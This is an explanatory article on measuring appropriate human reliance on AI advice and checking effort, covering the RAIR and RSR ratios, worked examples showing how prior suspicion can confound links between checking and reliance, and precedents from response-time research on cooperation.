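# Does checking AI answers improve reliance, or does suspicion cause the checking? Reverse causation in studies of checking effort

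## How checking effort and appropriate reliance are measured

Appropriate reliance on AI means following an AI system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions treat this as a central goal because AI systems make errors and people often accept them. People can guard against these errors by checking the advice before they decide, for example by opening a source, running a search or working through the problem again. Studies often find that people who check more also reject more of the AI's errors. This may be because checking improves their decisions. But people may also check mainly when they already suspect an error, in which case the checking results from good judgment and adds little to it.

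*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) reports an experiment that asked participants which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The chatbot's answer was Venezuela, but the correct answer is Colombia. A hypothetical person who sees the chatbot's answer opens a web page, reads for a minute and chooses Colombia. Opening the page caused the person to reject the chatbot's answer if they would otherwise have accepted it, but not if they already believed the answer was Colombia and opened the page for reassurance. A log of page visits and final answers would be identical in both cases.

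*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that clickable sources reduce reliance on incorrect answers. This is an effect of showing sources, and people can react to a source without opening it, so the finding doesn't settle whether checking improves reliance. To get closer to the effect of opening a source, a researcher needs to record what each person thought before seeing the AI's answer and what they did afterwards.

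### Initial answer, advice, final answer

The standard way to get the first record is the "judge-advisor system", a procedure from older research on human advice in which the judge decides alone, receives advice, and decides again. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) followed this procedure to build two widely used measures of appropriate reliance. They asked 200 people to classify 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake. For each review, participants gave an initial answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction, and could then change their answer. The researchers picked the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

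Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the trials where the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the trials where the initial answer was right and the AI was wrong. In the notation of Schemmer and colleagues, with sums over all trials *i*:

RAIR = Σ CAIRᵢ ÷ Σ CAᵢ

RSR = Σ CSRᵢ ÷ Σ IAᵢ

CAᵢ equals 1 when the initial answer is wrong and the AI is right, and 0 otherwise. CAIRᵢ ("correct AI reliance") equals 1 when CAᵢ is 1 and the final answer is right. IAᵢ equals 1 when the initial answer is right and the AI is wrong, and CSRᵢ ("correct self-reliance") equals 1 when IAᵢ is 1 and the final answer is right. Both ratios run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

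Both ratios are needed because a person who always adopts the AI's answer scores 1 on RAIR and 0 on RSR, while a person who never changes an answer scores 0 and 1. One ratio can also change without the other. In the hotel-review experiment, highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised RAIR from 30% to 39% (p = 0.05, at the edge of the usual threshold), while RSR stayed at about 70% in both groups. Final accuracy (54% and 56%) did not differ significantly between the groups, so accuracy alone would not have revealed this pattern.

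When people can check the AI's answers, these ratios may not measure only reliance on the AI, despite their names, because they don't record why people chose their final answers. For example, a person might start with a wrong answer, see the AI's right one, open a source, find the right answer there and switch to it. RAIR counts this as correct AI reliance, although the person may have switched entirely because of the source.

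### Twenty trials

Suppose one person answers 20 two-option questions. The AI is right on 14 and wrong on 6.

| Initial answer | AI advice | Final answer | Trials | Enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 4 | RAIR, as a success |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 2 | RAIR, as a failure |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 1 | RSR, as a success |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | RSR, as a failure |
| Right | Right | Right | 8 | Neither |
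| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 2 | Neither |

RAIR is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. RSR is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. This person accepts most of the AI's corrections and gives up most of their own right answers when the AI contradicts them.

Half of the trials, the ten on which the initial answer and the advice agreed, are excluded. Schemmer and colleagues leave them out because when the initial answer, the advice and the final answer all match, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the same reason for leaving such trials out. The exclusion is sensible for measuring reliance, but it omits some successful checks. If the person and the AI both start out wrong and a search turns up the right answer, neither ratio includes that success. Schemmer and colleagues regard such cases as collaboration between human and AI and place them outside their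 measure. In the biodiversity example, the person's success counts towards RSR only if the initial answer was Colombia. If the person had first said Venezuela or some third country, the trial would be excluded.

The ratios also show whether the person adds anything to the AI. Compared with the AI alone, the person gains RSR × 4 = 1 right answer by resisting the AI's error and loses (1 − RAIR) × 6 = 2 by refusing its corrections. The person therefore ends with 13 right answers out of 20, against 14 for the AI alone and 12 for the person's initial answers. Schemmer and colleagues use the term "appropriate reliance" only when the combined result beats both the human and the AI alone, which the participants in their own experiment did not achieve.

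An RSR of 0.25 based on four trials is very imprecise. One different decision would change it to 0 or 0.50. If the four trials are independent, an exact 95% confidence interval for this person's underlying rate runs from about 0.01 to 0.81. With three qualifying trials, the ratio can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, and with two it can only be 0, 0.50 or 1.

Published experiments often calculate each participant's RSR from only a few trials. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) compared people's reliance before and after a tutorial, using six logic questions each time. The AI was wrong on two of each six, so a participant's RSR for each set was based on at most two trials, and on none if their initial answers to both were wrong. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) gave each participant eight hotel reviews per condition,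 four of them with wrong AI advice. People classify these reviews correctly about 55% of the time. If their correct answers are independent, the average participant has 2.2 trials per condition that count towards RSR, and roughly a quarter of participants have one or none.

Averaging over a hundred people greatly reduces this noise, but correlating each person's effort with their RSR does not, because random error in the individual scores pulls the correlation towards zero. People with no qualifying trials have no score, and they tend to be the ones with the weakest initial answers. A treatment that alters the initial answers causes a further problem, since it changes which trials enter the ratios.

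*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks formal statistical grounding. The paper defines reliance as the probability of following the AI's recommendation. It then distinguishes two sources of loss, following the AI too often or too rarely and failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. Checking could plausibly affect either one, by making a person warier of the AI in general or better at picking out its errors.

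### Studies without an initial answer

Many researchers, with good reason, don't ask participants for an initial answer. Asking for one doubles the number of decisions and changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues concede that people who have already worked through a case may anchor on their first answer, and suspect that this kept RAIR low in their experiment. An initial answer also complicates research on checking, because participants see at once whether the AI disagrees with them, and disagreement is itself a reason for suspicion. Researchers who want to observe something like ordinary chatbot use therefore tend to show the AI's answer straight away.

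Studies can report how often people end up right when the AI is right and how often they do when it is wrong. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions each, with the AI right on four. In the group that saw no information about the AI's uncertainty, people ended up right on 82% of the questions where the AI was right and 53% of those where it was wrong. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment that fixed the AI's correctness at 70% and treated accepting about 70% of its answers as a sign of suitable reliance. Someone who accepted 70% of answers at random would meet that standard without telling right answers from wrong ones, so the paper has good reason to also compare accuracy on the incorrect answers alone. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that people overrode wrong advice with a correct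 answer 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The trouble with these figures is that they mix reliance with prior knowledge. As Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out, without a measure of performance before the advice, nobody can separate true reliance from an outcome that would have occurred anyway. For trials with wrong AI advice, the relation is:

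Accuracy when the AI is wrong = *p* × RSR + (1 − *p*) × *r*

Here *p* is the share of these trials on which the initial answer was right, and *r* is the share of the rest on which the person ends up right. In the 20-trial example, *p* is 4/6, RSR is 0.25 and *r* is 0, so the person ends up right on 1 of the 6 trials, or 17%. On the 14 trials where the AI was right, the same person ends up right on 12, or 86%.

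A second person might ignore the AI completely and keep every initial answer. If those answers are right on 12 of the 14 trials with right advice and 1 of the 6 trials with wrong advice, the split accuracies are again 86% and 17%. The proxy is therefore the same for both people, although they treat advice in nearly opposite ways. The second person's RAIR is 0 and RSR is 1, compared with 0.67 and 0.25 for the first.

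This matters most when a study compares people who chose to check with people who did not, because those who know more may reject more errors whether or not they open a source. Random assignment balances prior knowledge across groups on average, so a difference in accuracy on the AI's errors reflects the treatment. The proxy has one advantage over RSR, which is that it counts, through *r*, checks that correct an error the person shared with the AI.

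Experiments differ in which measures they report. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which sixteen reported accuracy, thirteen over-reliance, ten RAIR and nine RSR. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps, but that proportion may not be typical of the field, because the review included only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance and excluded those that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

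Papers also use the same label for different measures. "Over-reliance" sometimes means accepting wrong advice, whatever the initial answer was. For the first person in the example, that rate is 5 of 6 trials, or 0.83. Counting only the wrong-advice trials where the initial answer was right gives 3 of 4, or 0.75. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the same three trials, in which the person abandoned a right answer, by all trials where the initial answer differed from the advice, which gives 3 of 10, or 0.30. A reader comparing over-reliance rates across papers has to look up each paper's denominator.

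### What counts as checking

Measures of checking effort are less settled than measures of reliance. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed studies of how people handle false AI output and distinguished skepticism (close to what "suspicion" means here), verification and reliance. All 18 studies in their overview examine reliance, while six examine verification and two examine skepticism. They also distinguish attempted from successful verification, since a person can consult a source and still miss the error. Nearly every measure of effort captures attempts. Researchers sometimes use final accuracy as a stand-in for checking, but Blanchard and colleagues consider it only an indirect proxy.

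Time on task is the easiest measure to collect, because survey software records it anyway. It adds together reading, thinking, checking and looking out of the window, and a slow reader looks like a careful one. Design choices distort it too. He and colleagues disabled the submit button for 30 seconds on every task page, and Yazan and colleagues held back the button for the next page for ten. Such delays are useful against careless participants, but they compress differences at the quick end. Time can also stay flat while the form of checking changes. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw an uncertainty score for each step of the AI's reasoning clicked links on 32% of trials, against 56% in the group without scores, and ran fewer searches, yet the time they took did not differ significantly. Perhaps they spent the minutes on the scores. (The click figures need some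 care, as another passage of the paper puts link clicking in that same condition at no more than about 20%.)

Clicks and searches are closer to what most people mean by checking. They miss mental checks, such as testing an answer against what one knows, and they are weak evidence that the person read the page. The amount of checking found also depends on which activity the researcher records. Yazan and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that recorded every address they visited during the task. It did not record what they did on the page, and participants could delete entries. Links supplied by the chatbot made up only 1% of the pages visited outside AI tools. A study that logged only clicks on the AI's citations would have missed nearly all of this checking.

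The extension also recorded visits to other AI tools separately from visits to ordinary websites. Consulting other AI tools predicted higher accuracy, but ordinary web search did not, and a single count of pages would have hidden this difference. Neither result shows that consulting these sources improved accuracy.

A log of the order of actions can distinguish checking an AI's answer from other viewing, which a count alone cannot. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) classifies what people did when they could question an AI about a video or watch it themselves. Someone who asks the AI and then goes to the video is checking its answer, while someone who watches the relevant segment first and never asks the AI is not, although their total viewing time could be the same.

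Some tasks allow a stricter measure, the share of necessary information opened. The researcher decides in advance which items a person would need to see to establish whether the AI is right, hides each behind a click, and counts how many the person opens. Someone who opens three of four necessary records scores 0.75, and opening irrelevant ones does not raise the score. This measure comes closest to showing whether a check could have succeeded. But it works only when the researcher controls all the evidence, and a person may open a record without reading or understanding it.

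Self-reports can capture mental checking that logs miss, but people forget, overestimate and differ in what they count as checking. Yazan and colleagues consider the yes-or-no questions used in earlier work noisy. Villavicencio and colleagues collected both self-reports and logs, so the two can be roughly compared. In the group without uncertainty scores, people said they had used an internet search on about half of the questions, while the logs show searches on 34%. Some people may have searched outside the logged panel, and others may have overstated how often they searched.

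### Starting a check and continuing it

Most of these measures run together two decisions: whether to check at all, and how long to go on. For time spent checking, the average over all trials is a product:

Average checking time = share of trials with a check × average length of a check

If one group checks the AI's answer for 20 seconds on every trial and another checks for 100 seconds on one trial in five, both average 20 seconds per trial. But the first group briefly checks every AI error, while the second leaves four in five unchecked.

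Yazan and colleagues found that some participants checked regardless of the context and others trusted the chatbot by default. In a population like that, the average number of pages visited may match almost nobody's behavior. If the average rises, a few non-checkers could have started checking, or habitual checkers could have opened more tabs.

Whether a person checks and how long the check lasts also have to be interpreted differently. Every trial shows whether a person checked, so a researcher can compare all trials and all people. Length can be measured only on trials where someone chose to check, and those trials are a selected group, probably with harder questions or more doubtful people. Even among those trials, a short check may be lazy, or the first line of the source may have settled the matter. A long check may reflect care, a confusing page or a question with no clear answer. A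 common remedy is a two-part analysis, with one model for whether a check occurs and another for its length when it does. This requires a log of when a person leaves the AI's answer and when they come back, because those times can't be worked out from the total time on the question.

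## How suspicion can link checking to reliance without any benefit from checking

A log of when a check starts and ends doesn't show why the person started checking or kept going. A person may open a source because the AI's answer already looks wrong, keep reading because the source contradicts the AI, or stay on the page while deciding whether to change their own answer. In each case, the person's judgment about the AI's answer adds to the recorded time or clicks.

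### Three ways a judgment can produce effort

People can doubt an answer before they check it. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, most of them in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT. Among those who used such systems, 38% said they always verified the answers, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. One participant wrote, "I only verify them if the answers seem wrong or unclear to me." Someone who checks this way will probably reject a larger share of the answers they check than of those they don't, because they check the ones they already doubt. They might have rejected the same answers without checking, since, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, people can reject an answer without verifying a specific error.

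A check can also last longer because of what the person finds. Suppose the person with the biodiversity question opens a page that contradicts the chatbot. They reread the passage, open a second page to make sure and finish after 90 seconds. On another question, the page agrees with the chatbot and they close it after ten seconds. Over many questions, they would reject the chatbot's answer more often after long checks than after short ones. Opening the page helped, but they had the decisive information after ten seconds, and the other 80 may have changed nothing. Short checks can also go with rejection, since a flat contradiction sometimes ends a check at once.

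Changing an answer takes time too. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, showed 377 people 160 photographs and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. Participants answered with a slider, saw an AI recommendation and could then move the slider. The longer they took after the recommendation, the more likely they were to have moved it. The coefficient on the logarithm of time was 0.298 (standard error 0.014), which is large given that people moved the slider on only 21% of trials. If the model is linear and the logarithm natural, a doubling of time is associated with a rise of about 21 percentage points in the probability of moving the slider. Participants had nothing to look up, so they can't have spent this time opening sources. Kovach and colleagues warn against a causal reading, because the time partly results from deciding whether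 and how far to move the slider.

Reverse causation in the strict sense means that the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. Decision time fits this definition, because the choice to change an answer produces the extra seconds. Prior suspicion is strictly a common cause, since it produces both the check and the rejection. How to classify a discovery made during a check depends on the outcome being studied. If the outcome is noticing the AI's error, then the outcome lengthens the check, which is reverse causation. If the outcome is the final answer, the discovery is a common cause of that answer and of the later effort. All three are called reverse causation because they can lead readers to make the same mistake of crediting the effort with the good decision when a judgment about the answer came first and led to the effort.

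### The causal diagram

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point and each direct influence as an arrow. The simplest diagram for this problem has three points: suspicion, checking and the final answer. Arrows run from suspicion to both checking and the final answer. A third arrow may run from checking to the final answer, which is the effect studies of checking try to measure. Even without that third arrow, checking and the final answer would correlate because suspicion influences both. Statisticians call the route from checking back to suspicion and on to the final answer a back-door path.

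Researchers could control for suspicion by comparing trials with the same level of it, but they would have to measure it first. Blanchard and colleagues note that researchers often infer suspicion from a change in reliance instead. That inference doesn't help here because it uses reliance, the outcome, to measure one of its causes.

Data from ordinary chatbot use are consistent with a common cause. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 pairs of an AI response and the user's reply. Cues in the response, such as expressions of uncertainty and attributions to sources, were generally associated with more checking and more challenging by users. This would happen if the cues made people doubt the answer and the doubt led to both reactions. The evidence is weak, though, because the cues may be more common on topics where people check and challenge more.

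The causes of suspicion include whether the AI is wrong, what the person knows and how the answer reads. Disagreement with the person's initial answer is probably one of the most important. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, had 283 people predict whether university students would drop out, before and after seeing an AI's suggestion. People took 54% as long over the second decision when the AI agreed with their first as when it disagreed. RAIR and RSR remove this difference because they include only trials on which the initial answer and the advice conflict, but suspicion can still vary among those trials.

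Discovery and decision time need a more detailed diagram. Arrows in a causal diagram may not form a loop, so checking has to be split into two points, starting a check and continuing it. Starting a check leads to a finding, which influences both how long the check continues and the person's final answer. For decision time, an arrow runs from the decision to the recorded time. Total time on a question combines all of these, so its correlation with the outcome can't measure any one arrow.

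People also check for reasons that have little to do with doubt. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 US users of AI what motivated them to double-check AI-generated information. Reasons included ensuring accuracy for themselves (58.5%), ensuring it before sharing the information (52.2%), and an important or high-stakes subject (38.9%). On average, respondents were close to neutral about the statement that they don't fact-check unless the information seems obviously false. The more checking comes from habit, such as checking every medical answer whether or not it looks odd, the weaker the back-door path through suspicion becomes. However, high stakes could open another path if they also make people reluctant to accept advice.

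### An example in which checking has no effect

Suppose a person answers two-option questions, and on 100 trials their initial answer is right and the AI's is wrong. On 40 of these trials the person is suspicious, checks 80% of the time and rejects the advice 75% of the time. On the other 60 the person is not suspicious, checks 20% of the time and rejects the advice 25% of the time. At either level of suspicion, the person is as likely to reject the advice after a check as without one, so checking has no effect.

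Now take 100 trials on which the initial answer was wrong and the AI was right. The person is suspicious on only 20 of them, since right answers usually give less cause for doubt. Checking rates are the same as before. The person adopts the advice 25% of the time when suspicious and 75% of the time otherwise, and checking again has no effect on adoption.

| Trials | Suspicious? | Checked | Of these, final answer right | Unchecked | Of these, final answer right |
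|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial answer right, AI wrong | Yes | 32 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| | No | 12 | 3 | 48 | 12 |
| | All | 44 | 27 | 56 | 18 |
| Initial answer wrong, AI right | Yes | 16 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| | No | 16 | 12 | 64 | 48 |
| | All | 32 | 16 | 68 | 49 |

RSR is 61% (27 of 44) in checked trials and 32% (18 of 56) in unchecked trials. RAIR is 50% (16 of 32) in checked trials and 72% (49 of 68) in unchecked trials. If an experimenter made the person check every answer, or prevented all checking, RSR would be 45% and RAIR 65% in either case.

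Suspicion alone thus makes checking look good for RSR and bad for RAIR. A suspicious person rejects more advice of both kinds, and rejection is a success when the AI is wrong and a failure when it is right. When checking has no effect, the size of each gap is a product:

Success rate in checked trials − success rate in unchecked trials = (share of checked trials with suspicion − share of unchecked trials with suspicion) × (success rate with suspicion − success rate without)

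For RSR this is (0.73 − 0.14) × (0.75 − 0.25), or 0.29. For RAIR it is (0.50 − 0.06) × (0.25 − 0.75), or −0.22. The pattern would hardly show in overall accuracy, since across all 200 trials the person's final answer is right on 57% of the checked trials and 54% of the unchecked ones.

A study that reports only RSR can't separate a benefit of checking from the effect of suspicion, because both predict that people who check more have higher RSR. Reporting RAIR as well gives a partial test. If people mainly learn the truth by checking, both ratios should rise. But a positive link with RSR and a negative link with RAIR don't prove that checking has no benefit or no effect. A person who opens a source and finds it badly written may become warier of the AI's answer, whether or not the answer is right. Checking itself would then raise RSR and lower RAIR.

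### When the signs change

The RAIR and RSR gaps have opposite signs only if the person is suspicious of some right answers. The person in the example can already tell right from wrong answers to some extent, being suspicious of 40% of the AI's wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. (Villavicencio and colleagues found more web searches after wrong answers than after right ones in one of their groups, 0.34 against 0.16.) If the person were suspicious of only 5% of the right answers, the RAIR gap would shrink from 22 points to 8. At 0% it would disappear, while the RSR gap would stay at 29 points. A researcher would then see that checking went with better rejection of errors and no loss of good advice, which looks like strong evidence that checking works. But this pattern would arise because the person was suspicious only of wrong answers, and the checks would have contributed nothing.

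Whether the signs are opposite therefore depends on the source of the suspicion. Blanchard and colleagues distinguish skepticism prompted by features of the answer, such as an inconsistency, from skepticism about a type of content, such as medical guidance or citations. Someone who distrusts all AI citations will doubt right and wrong ones alike, which should produce clear opposite signs. Someone who reacts to inconsistencies will produce opposite signs only if right answers sometimes look inconsistent too.

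Differences in skill between people can also make both links positive. Suppose more skilled people check more often and are also better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice. Checked trials will then include a larger share of these people's decisions and show higher RSR and RAIR, even if checking doesn't help.

Difficult questions can reverse both signs. On a hard question, a person may doubt their own answer more than the AI's, and so both check the advice and adopt it. Suppose the person is unsure on 40 of 100 trials where their initial answer was right and on 60 of 100 where it was wrong. When unsure, they check 80% of the time and adopt the advice 75% of the time. Otherwise, they check 20% of the time and adopt the advice 25% of the time. RSR is then 39% in checked trials and 68% in unchecked ones, while RAIR is 68% in checked trials and 39% in unchecked ones. Checking has no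 effect here either, but a researcher might conclude that it makes people abandon correct answers.

Some evidence suggests that effort can be a sign of difficulty. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports that slower initial answers were slightly less likely to be right, even after controlling for image noise and differences between people. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, final answers that took more than 20 seconds were right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those that took less than two seconds. But difficulty may also discourage checking. In a pilot with just over 20 participants, *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025) found that 86% felt able to verify the AI's output on simple problems and 59% on complex ones. If unsure people check less and still defer to the AI, checking will again appear to raise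 RSR and lower RAIR.

Even when checking helps, its links to RSR and RAIR can keep their misleading signs. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of showing the suspicious person in the table the truth, in which case they answer correctly. These checks raise RSR in checked trials from 61% to 73% and RAIR from 50% to 65%. But RAIR in unchecked trials is still 72%, so checking would still look harmful for RAIR. That link would become positive only if checks revealed the truth more than 44% of the time. Such benefits are plausible. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Kim and others in which verifying sources improved people's judgment of when they could rely on an AI's answer but did not eliminate overreliance.

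Measuring effort by time adds another complication. If changing an answer takes longer than keeping it, long trials will contain more changes. A change is a failure on RSR trials and a success on RAIR trials, so longer times would go with lower RSR and higher RAIR. Suspicion predicts the opposite pattern, so the two effects could cancel out. Spillner and colleagues, whose participants chose between two options and had no slider to move, found no significant link between time spent on the second decision and switching to the AI's suggestion. The form of the advice also affects time. On numerical estimation questions in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants who saw advice that implied an answer without stating it spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first stage, as participants who saw ordinary advice. The paper concludes that longer engagement does not necessarily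 go with better reliance.

### The precedent from response times

Psychologists and economists have had a similar dispute about cooperation. Rand, Greene and Nowak reported in 2012 that people who decided quickly in a money-sharing game gave more to their group than people who decided slowly. They took this as a sign that cooperation is intuitive and that deliberation makes people more selfish. Their inference depends on treating a long response time as evidence of deliberation, much as a study of AI advice may treat a long check as evidence of careful verification.

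Rand later helped to show what was wrong with that inference in *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective* (Evans, Dillon and Rand, 2015), which reported seven studies. In the first three, people took longer over intermediate decisions than over very selfish or very cooperative ones. In two more, conflict between selfish and cooperative motives explained differences in response time between people. Making participants feel more conflicted slowed their decisions and led them to choose intermediate options more often. In the last two studies, encouraging people to rely on intuition increased cooperation but did not change how conflicted they felt or how extreme their decisions were. Slow decisions therefore came largely from conflict, which the researchers could separate from deliberation.

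Evans and Rand (2018), in *Cooperation and decision time*, explain how this produces contradictory correlations. In pooled data from 1,454 people, those who gave everything and those who gave nothing both decided quickly. Cooperation therefore looks slow in a study that happens to include many fully selfish people, because most of the fast decisions are selfish, and looks fast in a study with many fully cooperative people. *Social Environment Shapes the Speed of Cooperation* reports a similar reversal in repeated games, where cooperation was faster than defection in cooperative settings and slower in uncooperative ones.

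Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015), in *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, deliberately reversed the correlation between speed and contributions by changing the payoffs. They repeated the game from the original study with 175 people, each of whom received 40 units of money and decided how many to contribute to a group of four. For each unit contributed, every member received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the version. At 0.3, where contributing is expensive, the faster half of participants contributed 14% of their money and the slower half 38%. At 0.9, where contributing costs little, the faster half contributed 70% and the slower half 58%. At 0.5, the value in the original study, the difference was not significant. If cooperation were simply the intuitive response, faster people should have given more in all three versions. The results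 fit better with people deciding quickly when they clearly prefer one option and slowly when the options are close.

Krajbich and colleagues used two other datasets to control for how strongly people preferred one option. In the first, 25 people each made 70 choices between a selfish and a more generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. The researchers used each person's choices to estimate how much more that person valued one option than the other on each trial. When preferences were equally strong, selfish and generous choices did not differ significantly in speed. Selfish choices had been faster overall because people more often found the selfish option clearly better.

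The second dataset came from 41 people who chose between $25 immediately and an equal or larger sum later. Across all 216 choices per person, immediate and delayed choices did not differ significantly in speed. When Krajbich and colleagues kept only the 140 on which the immediate payment should have been relatively attractive, immediate choices were significantly faster than delayed ones, so selecting trials was enough to create the difference. RAIR and RSR also select trials, so a link between time and either ratio may partly reflect which questions qualify.

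In the data of Krajbich and colleagues, people took longer over choices that were unusual for them. If an AI is usually right and people accept most of its advice, rejecting it is the unusual choice and may be slow for that reason alone. Longer total time would then go with a higher RSR even if no one had verified the advice. Researchers could test this by making the AI less accurate, so that rejection became common, and seeing whether the link between time and RSR weakened or reversed.

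The precedent applies more directly to time than to clicks or sources opened. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* divides response time on questions that create a conflict into the time spent detecting and resolving the conflict and the time spent producing the answer. An observer sees only the total and can't tell whether the answer came from an intuitive or a deliberative process. A record that someone opened a source is at least evidence that they could have learned something new. But prior suspicion is still a problem, because suspicious people open more sources too.

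Evans and Rand distinguish the time people choose to take from the time an experimenter imposes. They argue that self-chosen time mostly tracks conflict, so researchers have to manipulate deliberation, for example with time pressure, to learn whether it changes cooperation. They cite a meta-analysis of 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants, in which promoting intuition increased cooperation in games where selfishness always paid more. The effect remains contested. *A quantitative description of the transition between intuitive altruism and rational deliberation* notes that the original claim about time pressure failed in a registered replication with 21 experiments.

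## Whether AI errors make people check more

Krajbich and colleagues changed the payoffs of a game to learn what slow decisions meant. Researchers who study AI advice can similarly vary whether the AI's answer is right and treat checking effort as the outcome, to see whether people check wrong answers more than right ones.

### What randomly assigned errors can show

Suppose a researcher writes two AI answers to each question, one right and one wrong, and tosses a coin to decide which one each participant sees. The participant's knowledge and diligence can't affect the toss, so if people check the wrong answers more, the errors caused the extra checking. This works only if each question appears with both answers. If the same questions always come with wrong answers, other differences between the questions could also affect how much people check.

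The toss doesn't show how an error led to extra effort. The answer may have looked odd from the start, a source may have contradicted it, or the person may have needed time to change their mind, and total time on the question includes all of these. Whether a person opens any source is more informative, because nobody can react to a source before opening it. If people open a source more often when the AI is wrong, they must have doubted the answer before they checked it. A count of all clicks or searches on a trial is less informative, because people may open a second source in response to what they found in the first.

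The average effect of errors on checking is also a limited guide to the distortion in RSR. RSR covers only trials where the AI is wrong, so the distortion comes from people suspecting some wrong answers and not others. In the earlier example in which checking had no effect, people checked 44% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. If they had suspected right answers as often as wrong ones, they would have checked 44% of both, and an experiment would have found that errors don't affect checking. The misleading 29-point gap in RSR would have been the same, so a null result doesn't rule out reverse causation.

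### Errors that people can notice before checking

An error can prompt a check only if the person has some sign of it, such as a conflict with their own answer. In the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues, response times suggest that people took longer after a recommendation that contradicted their belief. When the recommendation confirmed a belief they were nearly certain of and they did not move the slider, they took a median of two seconds. Their revisions followed the same general pattern whether the AI was right or wrong, so they seem to have reacted to disagreement with little sense of whether the AI had made an error.

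This limits how far errors can raise checking. With two options, a person whose own answer is right with probability *a* disagrees with the AI on a share *a* of its wrong answers and a share 1 − *a* of its right ones. If only disagreement prompts extra checks, and *a* is the same for both kinds of trial, then:

Extra checking on wrong answers = (2*a* − 1) × extra checking after disagreement

Participants in the age-guessing experiment were right 61.8% of the time before they saw any advice. If people with that accuracy had sources to open, and disagreeing with the AI raised their chance of checking by 20 percentage points, an AI error would raise that chance by less than five points. The increase would be 16 points for experts who are right 90% of the time and zero for people who are guessing.

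AI errors should therefore increase checking only slightly when laypeople face hard questions. Villavicencio and colleagues gave their eight medical questions to people without medical jobs, and the AI was wrong on half. Participants saw either no information about the AI's uncertainty, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of its reasoning, or shading on individual words. In the group with a score for each step, people searched the web on an estimated 33.9% of trials with a wrong answer and 15.7% of trials with a right one (a table in the paper gives 31.6% and 14.8%). In the groups with word-level shading or no uncertainty information, checking did not differ significantly between wrong and right answers. Kim and others likewise found that people clicked on sources at nearly equal rates for right and wrong answers.

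Even the significant result is weaker evidence than it looks, because everyone received wrong answers to the same four questions. All four were about drugs, while three of the four questions with right answers were about diseases and their symptoms. People may be more likely to look up drugs than diseases. The topic is probably not the whole explanation, since the group without uncertainty information answered the same questions and showed no significant gap. But people in that group reported relying on a web search more often when the AI was wrong (57.0% of trials, against 48.3%), so there may have been a smaller gap that eight questions were too few to detect.

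The gap in the group with step scores also seems to come mainly from fewer searches on right answers. When the AI was wrong, this group searched about as often (33.9%) as the group without uncertainty information across all eight questions (34.2%). When the AI was right, the group with step scores searched less than half as often. On this reading, the scores reassured people about right answers, and errors did not change how often they checked.

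Participants ended up less confident in the AI's answer when it was wrong, with an average rating of 2.80 out of 5, compared with 4.20 when it was right, in the group without uncertainty information. But they gave these ratings along with their final answers, after any checks, so some of the doubt probably came from what they had found. To measure suspicion before a check, a researcher would have to ask for the rating before participants could open a link or run a search.

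Self-reports of checking have a similar problem. In the group with one score for the whole answer, participants said they based their final answer partly on the AI's links for 64.6% of the questions the AI got right and 50.7% of those it got wrong. They may have opened links equally often in both cases and mentioned them when the links supported the AI.

In their comments, participants said they had checked because of high uncertainty scores, many shaded words, complicated questions, inconsistent reasoning, and broken or irrelevant links. Some errors come with more of these cues than others. The AI wrongly said that the allergy medicine Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort, arguing that a steroid spray delivers more antihistamine activity than an antihistamine does. Anyone who knows what Benadryl is can doubt that at once. The AI also wrongly said that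 US regulators have approved spironolactone for acne, but its explanation of how the drug reduces acne reads smoothly and contains no sign that the approval claim is false.

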